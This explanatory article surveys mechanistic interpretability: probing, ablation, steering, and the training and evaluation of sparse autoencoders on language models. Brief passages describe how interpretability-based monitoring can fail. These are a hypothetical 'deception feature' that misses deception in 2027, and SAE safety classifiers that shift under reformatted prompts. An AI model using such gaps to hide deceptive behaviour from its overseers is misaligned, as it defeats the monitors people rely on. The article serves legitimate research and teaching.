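# Mechanistic interpretability of large language models: what it can show, and why its methods often do not carry over to open-weight and multimodal models

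## What mechanistic interpretability examines and what it needs from a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, which the network computes anew for every input. They try to establish what these numbers represent and how some of them cause others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes other interpretability methods that leave out the computation between input and output: behavioural methods vary the input and record the output, and attributional methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the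 output.

Researchers initially aimed to describe models completely. Elhage and Nanda's group attempted this for simplified models of at most two layers, and judged that doing the same for full-sized models remained a very long way off. Many researchers now have more modest goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that it can check against measurable tasks on current models.

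### A transformer in one pass

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, "Harvard" is one token after a space and two ("Har" and "vard") otherwise (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

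The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, and gets a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and thousands or more in a large one. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the stream *x* into a new *x* like this:

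*x*(mid) = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*(next) = *x*(mid) + MLP(*x*(mid))

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a score for every earlier token, then copies a transformed part of the stream from the high-scoring positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, passes each entry through a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A neuron's input weights determine what pattern in the stream switches it on, and its output weights determine what it then adds to the stream. Many recent models add an extra multiplication, called a gate, but otherwise work the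 same way.

After the last layer, another matrix, called the unembedding, converts the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because every block only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions from the embedding and from every block, and a researcher can examine each contribution separately. This additive structure also means that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but entirely different numbers. Elhage and colleagues (2021) therefore describe the stream as having no "privileged basis". The seventeenth number in the stream, for example, has no meaning of its own, and there is no reason to expect it to play the same role in two separately trained models.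 In contrast, the function that suppresses negative values acts on each neuron individually, which makes the model somewhat more likely to represent meaningful quantities with single neurons.

### Features, directions and crowded neurons

In this report, an activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Gurnee's group uses the word for properties of the input that most people would recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) objected to such definitions because a model might represent something real that nobody yet understands. They preferred to define a feature as anything that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate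 a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation of how an activation, which is a list of numbers, can hold features. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers, and the activation is roughly a weighted sum of these patterns.

activation ≈ (strength of feature 1) × (direction 1) + (strength of feature 2) × (direction 2) + …

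The classic evidence for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". But researchers have also found models that represent the days of the week in a circle, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* counts against a strict form of the hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, conclude more narrowly that the circle contradicts only the assumption that one feature needs exactly one direction, since it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace.

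Finding the directions is hard because a single neuron often responds to more than one feature. A neuron in an image model may respond to both cats and cars, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the resulting doubt about neurons as units of meaning back to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 study of image models. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. Gurnee's group looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found many that looked nearly perfect on the test phrases, but in a much wider body of text these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest responses in ten billion tokens fell on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who looked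 only at those examples would have misidentified what the neuron responds to.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which a single number *h* holds two features. "Is French" adds 1 to *h* and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1, so the positive part of *h* indicates the first feature and the negative part the second. This fails only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two cancel to zero. If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the other, that happens once in ten thousand texts, and this readout recovers about 99% of the variation in each feature. A purely linear readout, which cannot cut off negative values, recovers at most half. A weak result from a linear test therefore does not prove that a feature is missing.

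Networks learn such schemes on their own, at least when they are small. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

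Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, because a rotation can produce them without it. If two features that each align with one neuron are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features' directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Gurnee and colleagues found better evidence in a real language model. Three neurons in one layer each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated inputs, but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the group observed. Superposition predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from early layers of fairly small models.

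Most researchers responded by looking for directions instead of neurons, mainly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for going back to neurons.

### Probing, ablating and steering for French

Nearly every method in the field builds on three operations, and one feature, "this text is in French", is enough to show them.

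Probing means training a simple classifier to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations. To detect French, for example, a researcher runs texts in French and other languages through the model, records the activations at some layer, and fits a direction *w* and a threshold so that the product of *w* with the activation is high for French and low otherwise. The researcher then tests the classifier on texts that were not used to fit it. Gurnee's group did this with multilingual documents from the European Parliament on seven models from Pythia, an open-weight family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited the classifier to a handful of neurons, and in the extreme case to one. A single neuron was enough to detect French, because some neurons in the middle layers are active almost only on French text. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language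 Models* (2024) uses a similar labelling, with 1 for French and 0 for other languages such as German and Chinese, and also keeps the lowest-ranked neurons.

The quality of a probe depends on its examples. Gurnee's group averaged activations over each passage. These averages don't show whether a neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so the group went back and checked activations token by token. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text. Probing cannot establish whether this is an error or part of how the model represents French.

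A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers ablate a component, which means they remove it and see what changes. They ablate a neuron by setting its value to zero or to its average. They ablate a direction *w* of length one by subtracting from each activation *h* its projection onto *w*, which leaves *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. When Gurnee's group zeroed a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, the model's prediction error rose by 8% on average on French text and hardly changed on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise on French text was 0.2%. The larger model has about forty times as many neurons and may well distribute the same function across several, so a small effect from removing one of them does not mean that the model makes no use of a text's language.

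Results for the untouched languages matter as much as results for the damaged one, because disabling almost any part of a model makes it somewhat worse. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (2024) gives an example from BLOOM-7B1, a multilingual open-weight model, which had to continue the opening of Genesis in English. The model produced a list of angels, jinn, animals and stones when its English neurons were turned off, but kept reciting Genesis when its French or Chinese neurons were turned off instead. This is only one passage, but it illustrates the comparison needed. A related technique, patching, replaces an activation with the one the model computed on a different input, which tests a more specific alternative than setting it to zero.

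Steering instead adds a multiple of the chosen direction, *h* + α*w*, while the model processes a prompt, and the researcher looks for a change in behaviour. If *w* represents "French", an English prompt should start to get French continuations as α grows. Changing a few neurons can be enough. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the" and forced three neurons in one layer to a high value, which amounts to adding those neurons' output weights to the stream. The model's next word changed from "truth" to "lie". Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without the intervention.

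Shi and colleagues arrange such claims in six levels. For French, these would be roughly: (1) the activations contain information about French; (2) a specified type of decoder can recover it accurately; (3) the model stores it along the direction found; (4) a reconstruction of the activation can replace the original without changing what the model does; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the route claimed; and (6) the whole account predicts the results of experiments that were not used to build it. A good probe reaches the second level, and a good ablation or steering experiment contributes evidence for the fifth. Passing one level does not guarantee passing the higher ones. For example, a replacement can preserve the output, as the fourth level requires, but compute it differently, which rules out the sixth.

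### Who can look inside

All three operations need access to activations, which most people who use the strongest models do not have. Companies that sell access to closed models accept prompts and return text, and Fiotto-Kaufman's group points out that they withhold the activations and gradients this research requires. (A gradient measures how much the output would change with a small change in each internal number.) In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access to everything inside the model. They list mechanistic interpretability among the techniques that black-box access rules out.

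Outside evaluators whom a developer admits have an intermediate level of access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI let it evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface and read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave similar access to their most capable internal models. This is much more than a customer gets, but it is still only text, which evaluators cannot use to ablate a neuron.

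| Position | What is within reach | What that permits |
|---|---|---|
| User of a closed model | Prompts and replies | Behavioural tests |
| Admitted evaluator, on the terms METR describes | Also raw chains of thought, unreleased models and some internal information | Closer reading of behaviour, but no probing, ablation or steering |
| Holder of open weights | Weights, activations and gradients | Probing, ablation, steering and further training |
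| Developer, for its own models | All of these, plus training data and records | The same, and tracing a feature back to training |

Researchers who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Fiotto-Kaufman's group cites a 530-billion-parameter model that needs a terabyte of graphics-processor memory just to run. The group's solution is a shared service that keeps large open models loaded and runs experiments that researchers submit. Closed models could in principle be made available in a similar way, through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any procedure they like on a model but not copy its parameters.

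### Three things that can transfer

Much of the published interpretability work was done on open-weight models, including every French experiment above, so the claim that the methods do not transfer to such models cannot be literally true. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues classified 184 interpretability papers by the largest open-weight model each one used. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. It is unclear whether the results of these papers hold for large and capable models. Some of the best-known measurements, meanwhile, come from companies' reports on their own closed models, and Shi's group notes that outsiders can read the methods but have little chance of repeating them.

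The complaint makes sense only once it is clear what was supposed to carry over.

A **recipe** is a procedure, such as "label texts by language, record activations, fit a probe". It transfers if someone can refit it to a new model and get similarly good results. It fails if, after comparable effort, the new probe does no better than a trivial baseline on tests that the old one passed. Gurnee's group expects a labelled dataset to work for almost any model, apart from differences in how models split text into tokens, but warns that larger models may use narrower features than the labels describe.

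A **trained tool** is the specific object the procedure produced, such as one French direction with its particular numbers. It transfers if it works unchanged on another model's activations, and fails if its accuracy there drops to chance. Failure is expected between unrelated models. A direction with 512 entries does not fit a model whose stream has 4,096, and even if two models have the same width, there is no reason for the numbers to agree, because the stream can be rotated freely. The test is informative mainly for related models, such as a model and a further-trained version of it.

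A **finding** is a statement about a model, such as "one neuron responds to French, and removing it harms French text". It transfers if a second model, examined with tools fitted to that model, shows the same thing. A failure to transfer can be reported only after showing that the tools work on the second model, because a bad probe can make a neuron seem absent when it is there. A finding can also transfer partially. In the Pythia family, the method worked and found French neurons at every model size, but the effect of removing one shrank from 8% to 0.2%. This is a success for someone who only wants to know whether the neuron exists, but not for someone who wants to control the model's French by switching it off.

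Making a transformer's weights public does not change how it computes. When a finding from a closed model does not appear in an open one, the cause must be a difference in size, architecture, training or the quality of the tools used to study them. Outsiders can vary these only for the open model, so their failed replications often won't show which difference is responsible.

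## Training a sparse dictionary on a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions by reconstructing each of a model's activations from only a few dictionary entries. Researchers use SAEs when they do not know in advance which features to look for. Unlike a probe, an SAE does not need labelled texts. It trains on a very large number of activations, and researchers find out afterwards what its entries respond to.

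If the superposition hypothesis holds and most features are rarely active, each activation should be a sum of a few directions from a long list, and searching for the sum with the fewest directions might recover them. Older algorithms for this problem are more powerful than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decided against them partly because they might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP block, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features.

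### Choosing a layer and collecting activations

Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream or on the output of a single block. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP block has neurons, so training takes less compute, and they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on activations five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, where they expected many features but not yet specialization in predicting the next token.

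To cover several layers, researchers usually train a separate SAE for each. Because the residual stream carries information forward, many of the entries in these SAEs represent the same things. *ReSAE* (2026) proposes fitting a linear map that predicts each chosen layer from the previous one, then training the SAE only on what the map fails to predict.

The researcher next runs a large body of text through the model and records the activations at the chosen layer, with each token supplying one training example. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), for example, used a billion tokens of web text in sequences of at most 128 tokens in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Concepts that are rare in the text will also be rare in the recorded activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe specialised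 sampling as one way to capture such concepts.

Most groups also rescale the activations. Templeton's group multiplied them all by one constant, while Gao's group scaled each activation to length one. Rescaling affects what the dictionary learns because the training loss weights errors on large activations more heavily than errors on small ones.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The two remaining settings are the width, which is the number of entries in the dictionary, and the sparsity, which is how many entries may be active at once. The SAE's encoder computes a strength *f* for every entry from the activation *x*. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction *d* by that entry's strength and adds the results to give the rebuilt activation *x̂*.

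*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

*W* has one row per entry, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. In the original version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the strengths, so it is usually smaller for a solution that uses few entries. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise training could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

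Lowering one term tends to raise the other, and a low loss is not the goal in itself. Gao's group note that an infinitely wide dictionary with an entry for every possible direction would explain nothing, even though it could rebuild every activation perfectly with a single active entry.

Researchers usually call the dictionary entries features or latents. The loss doesn't require an entry to match a property that the model represents, so "feature" is a slightly optimistic name.

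### A worked example with three entries

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, the dictionary has three entries, and the offsets are zero.

- Entry 1, "French": (1, 0)
- Entry 2, "mentions a dog": (0, 1)
- Entry 3, "program code": (−0.6, −0.8)

If the encoder uses the same directions, an entry's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. A French sentence about a dog has the activation (2, 3). The scores are 2, 3 and −0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −3.6. ReLU removes the negative score, and the decoder computes 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), which matches the activation exactly. A line of code with the activation (−3, −4) has the scores −3, −4 and 5. ReLU keeps only the 5, and the decoder computes 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4). Two numbers can therefore represent three features, provided that code rarely appears together with French or dogs.

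A second token has an activation close to zero, (0.1, 0), and its scores are 0.1, 0 and −0.06. The main SAE variants treat these two tokens differently.

The L1 penalty makes the strengths too small. With λ = 1, rebuilding (2, 3) exactly gives a squared error of 0 and a penalty of 5, for a total of 5. Strengths of 1.5 and 2.5 give an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 4, for a total of 4.5. Training minimizes this total, so it lowers the strengths. The encoder can produce the lower values by learning an offset of −0.5.

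**TopK**, which Gao's group used, keeps the *k* highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing *k*, without a penalty. With *k* = 1, TopK keeps the dog entry for the first token and drops the French one. For the second token, it still keeps one entry, with a strength of 0.1.

**BatchTopK** shares the budget across all the tokens in a batch. With *k* = 1, two tokens share two slots, and both go to the French sentence about the dog. On real activations, Bussmann's group found that some tokens used a single entry and others more than 80. A token's features should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so after training a fixed threshold replaces the shared budget. Bussmann's group set this threshold by taking the smallest strength kept in each batch and averaging it over many batches.

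**JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each entry. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. Training penalizes the number of active entries (L0) rather than their total strength. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) solves this with an artificial gradient that applies only to scores close to the threshold.

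| Variant | Strengths for (2, 3) | Rebuilt as | (0.1, 0) rebuilt as | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 1 | 1.5, 2.5, 0 | (1.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | 0.51 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | (0.1, 0) | 4 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 1 on average | 2, 3, 0 | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1 | 2, 3, 0 | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0.01 |

The example favors BatchTopK, which has no advantage over TopK when every token needs the same number of entries. In experiments by Bussmann's group, BatchTopK rebuilt activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, two small open-weight models. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level. However, when the researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the model, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. A practical drawback of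 JumpReLU is that researchers cannot set the number of active entries directly and have to search for a penalty that produces the number they want.

### Labelling the entries with a language model

After training, an entry is only a direction with an index number. To find out what it responds to, researchers collect the passages on which it is strongest and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude the 25 strongest examples for each entry, with the strengths marked.

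The strongest examples can be misleading, as with the neuron in the previous section that seemed to detect "Schönhe". Templeton's group therefore also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well roughly a thousand activations of each of four selected features, including weak ones, fitted the proposed description. The best known of the four is the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones included references to other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, and that its name therefore gives a false sense of security.

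Labels can also be too broad. Gao's group describe a feature from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because the word is present whenever the feature fires (good recall), but its precision is poor because "stop" often appears without the feature firing. Gao's group expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific, and they found precision impractical to measure for free-form English labels.

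They tried a kind of label that takes less computation to produce and is made of word patterns. For each example, a program finds the shortest stretch of text that still activates the entry, then checks which of its tokens can be blanked out. Results varied widely, with one entry's pattern having a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's 0.06 and 0.05. Lamsiyah's group treat a label as a hypothesis that is weakly supported until it predicts the feature's behaviour on new passages, including ones that nearly fit the label but should not activate the feature.

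### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In October 2023, Bricken's group trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of the transformer's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The group trained on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. Many of its entries had a single recognisable meaning, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used.

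In May 2024, Templeton's group reported three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. Some entries responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the group had trained the dictionaries on text alone. A month later, Gao's group reported that it had used 40 billion tokens to train a 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4.

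Both groups found that the loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as the computation used for training grows. In Gao's GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the dictionary's width to the power 0.65. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and, since each token also takes about twice as much computation to process, about three times the computation overall. Larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so a researcher who moves to a larger model cannot simply keep the old settings.

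### Dead features

Some entries never activate. Templeton's group counted an entry as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens. By this measure, 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest had roughly 12 million live entries, only about four times as many as the middle one, although it had eight times as many entries in total.

A dead entry receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot bring it back. Bricken's group periodically reset dead entries to match activations that the SAE rebuilt badly. Gao's group found that up to 90% of entries died without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by making two changes. They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder, as in the worked example, and added a second loss, AuxK, which trains dead entries to rebuild whatever the live ones miss.

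Features can also die for a different reason when researchers apply the same recipe to other kinds of model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical SAEs on several models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They traced the difference to a constant offset in the activations. Suppose we added (100, 0) to every activation in the worked example. Entry 1 would then fire on everything. Entry 3's scores would all fall by 60, so the line of code would score 5 − 60 = −55 and the entry would be dead before training began.

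Simon's group measure the problem with γ, the length of the average activation divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For a ReLU encoder at the start of training, their formula for the fraction of dead entries is

dead fraction = Φ(−*C*/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 activations. This gives practically none at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's value. Competition under TopK kills many more. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death from negative scores and 0.89 with death under TopK.

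Subtracting the average activation before training is a simple remedy. For AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of entries dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Language models are the easiest case, since Simon's group could train SAEs without dead features on all of its language models. The offset is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that 65% of the entries in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary were dead, but it matters for anyone applying the recipe to vision or biology models, who can compute γ before any training.

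### Splitting, absorption and the part left over

Feature splitting occurs when a concept that a person would expect to find in one entry is spread across several. For example, a small dictionary might have one entry for text in French, while a larger one has separate entries for recipes, law and song lyrics in French. Each entry may be easy to label, but someone who monitors only the recipes entry will miss most of the French text.

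Absorption is harder to notice. An entry seems to represent a general concept but does not activate on some examples of it, because a more specific entry activates instead. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry for "words starting with S" that covers only some of those words.

The loss encourages this. Suppose the word "snake" has two features, "starts with S" and "is a snake", with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each. Two separate entries would have a total strength of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), and uses one slot instead of two. The word "snake" always starts with S, so the SAE loses no accuracy by merging them. The "starts with S" entry then does not activate on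 "snake", although the model still represents the first letter.

An inactive entry is therefore not evidence that the information is absent. The blog post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* gives a deliberately odd safety example, a "deception" feature that has learned "deception, except deception in 2027". Nobody has reported such a feature, but the examples that activate it most strongly would look normal.

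No SAE rebuilds activations completely. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. To test how much the missing part matters, Gao's group substituted the rebuilt activations into GPT-4 and measured how well it still predicted text. Their SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on a common measure that compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. By another comparison, GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

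More training would not necessarily eliminate the reconstruction error. Gao's group could fit their scaling results well only by including an error term that does not shrink to zero with scale, perhaps because activations contain structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. Lamsiyah's group recommend that researchers editing one feature compute the error *x* − *x̂* first and add it back afterwards, so that they do not mistake the effect of poor reconstruction for the effect of the edit.

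### Averaging over a whole turn

An ordinary SAE gives every token a separate set of features. With 128 active features per token, a 500-token reply produces 64,000 feature activations, many of which concern particular words or punctuation. *Priors in Time* (2025) attributes part of this problem to the method's assumption that activations at different positions are independent, which is false for language. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) respond by training some features to have similar strengths on neighbouring tokens.

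Der's group used a simpler method, averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in each turn of a conversation and training an otherwise ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the averages. Details that change from token to token largely cancel out, while topic and tone remain. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with a dictionary of 32,768 entries. Training on 1.58 million turns took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

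In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95. The ordinary SAE's top features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had a feature labelled as incorrect answers to digit puzzles.

The group ran two main comparisons on 2,000 new turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the discrimination test, the judge saw a list of feature descriptions and had to pick the matching turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, which often mention specific words. In the coverage test, the judge chose which of two lists described a turn more completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which announced the work in June, reports that the judge preferred turn-averaged features 77% of the time. The full paper gives 79.7%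 against the same kind of per-token list used in the discrimination test.

The coverage test somewhat favours averaging, because the judge compared each list with a summary of the turn's overall content, form and voice. A measure without a judge, based on the similarity between feature descriptions and parts of the summary, gave the same order but a smaller gap, 0.663 against 0.617. When Der's group used the turn-averaged SAE on single tokens, its error was 1.8 times the size of the signal, which is worse than always outputting zero. The method is therefore useful for describing a long reply as a whole, but not for explaining why the model chose a particular word.

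### Masking, scaling and changed prompts

Narayanaswamy's group tried to reduce absorption by changing the training text. They replaced a random 30% of the tokens in each passage with "..." before feeding it to the language model. Features that normally occur together then appear separately more often, so merging them is less useful. They tested this on two small open-weight models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary with smaller dictionaries nested inside it, a design that already reduces absorption.

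With about 20 active entries per token, masking modestly raised the score for avoiding absorption, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma, while explained variance fell by less than one percentage point. Allowing 40 active entries without masking raised the scores more, to 91.6 and 97.4. With 80 entries, masking made Gemma's score slightly worse. Masking is therefore most useful to someone who needs a very sparse dictionary.

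A model's final matrix, the unembedding, amplifies some directions in the activation more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, training an SAE on the resulting word scores weights errors in the first direction 10,000 times as heavily as errors in the second. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (October 2026) removed this amplification and tested the result on artificial data for which they knew the true directions. The match between learned and true directions improved from 0.506 to 0.913, where 1 is perfect.

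The advantage reversed on generated data whose true directions were sparse only after amplification, where removing the amplification reduced the match from 0.836 to 0.482. On three small language models, ordinary SAEs trained directly on the activations came within 0.0124 of the new method's explained variance. Researchers who train on word scores should check the scaling, but those who train on the residual stream have little to gain.

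In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) took 27 existing SAEs for eight open-weight models and recorded which features changed when the same request appeared in a different form. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper caused larger recurring changes than small edits to wording or punctuation. On new variants of the same prompts, the features Mei and Ma had selected changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features.

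These shifts can affect tools built on the features. Mei and Ma trained safety classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then altered the prompts. When the classifier's score changed, at most 20 recurring features per prompt accounted for 43% of the total feature contributions to that change on Gemma and 56% on Llama. A researcher who plans to monitor formatted chats should therefore test the dictionary on formatted chats, even if its labels look convincing on plain text.

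## Checking whether the dictionary found anything real

An SAE produces thousands of directions whether or not the model uses any of them, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort. They measure how well the dictionary rebuilds activations, check its labels on new text, repeat both measurements on a random baseline, train a second dictionary, and compare the dictionary with simpler methods on a practical task. SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of such tests, covers reconstruction, labelling, concept detection and targeted editing.

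### Reconstruction

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always outputting the average activation *x̄*:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) ÷ (mean of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Loss recovered, which Gao's group used on GPT-4, instead measures how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones. A low score on either measure shows that the dictionary misses something, but a high score cannot show that its entries match the model's own features, because many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations.

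Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions. The researchers gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in its dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

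The group then made some directions far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. Although all four SAE types now explained about the same share of the variance (71%), TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones, but TopK also recovered features best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

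### Labels on new text

The next test is whether an entry's label predicts which passages activate it. In the version Korznikov's group used, GPT-4o-mini writes a label from up to 15 of the passages that activate an entry most. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then reads 100 passages, half of which activate the entry, and uses the label to guess which ones do. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the guesses were right 90% of the time on average. Such scores helped make SAEs popular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that dictionary entries consistently beat the baselines, even when only randomly chosen passages counted towards the score.

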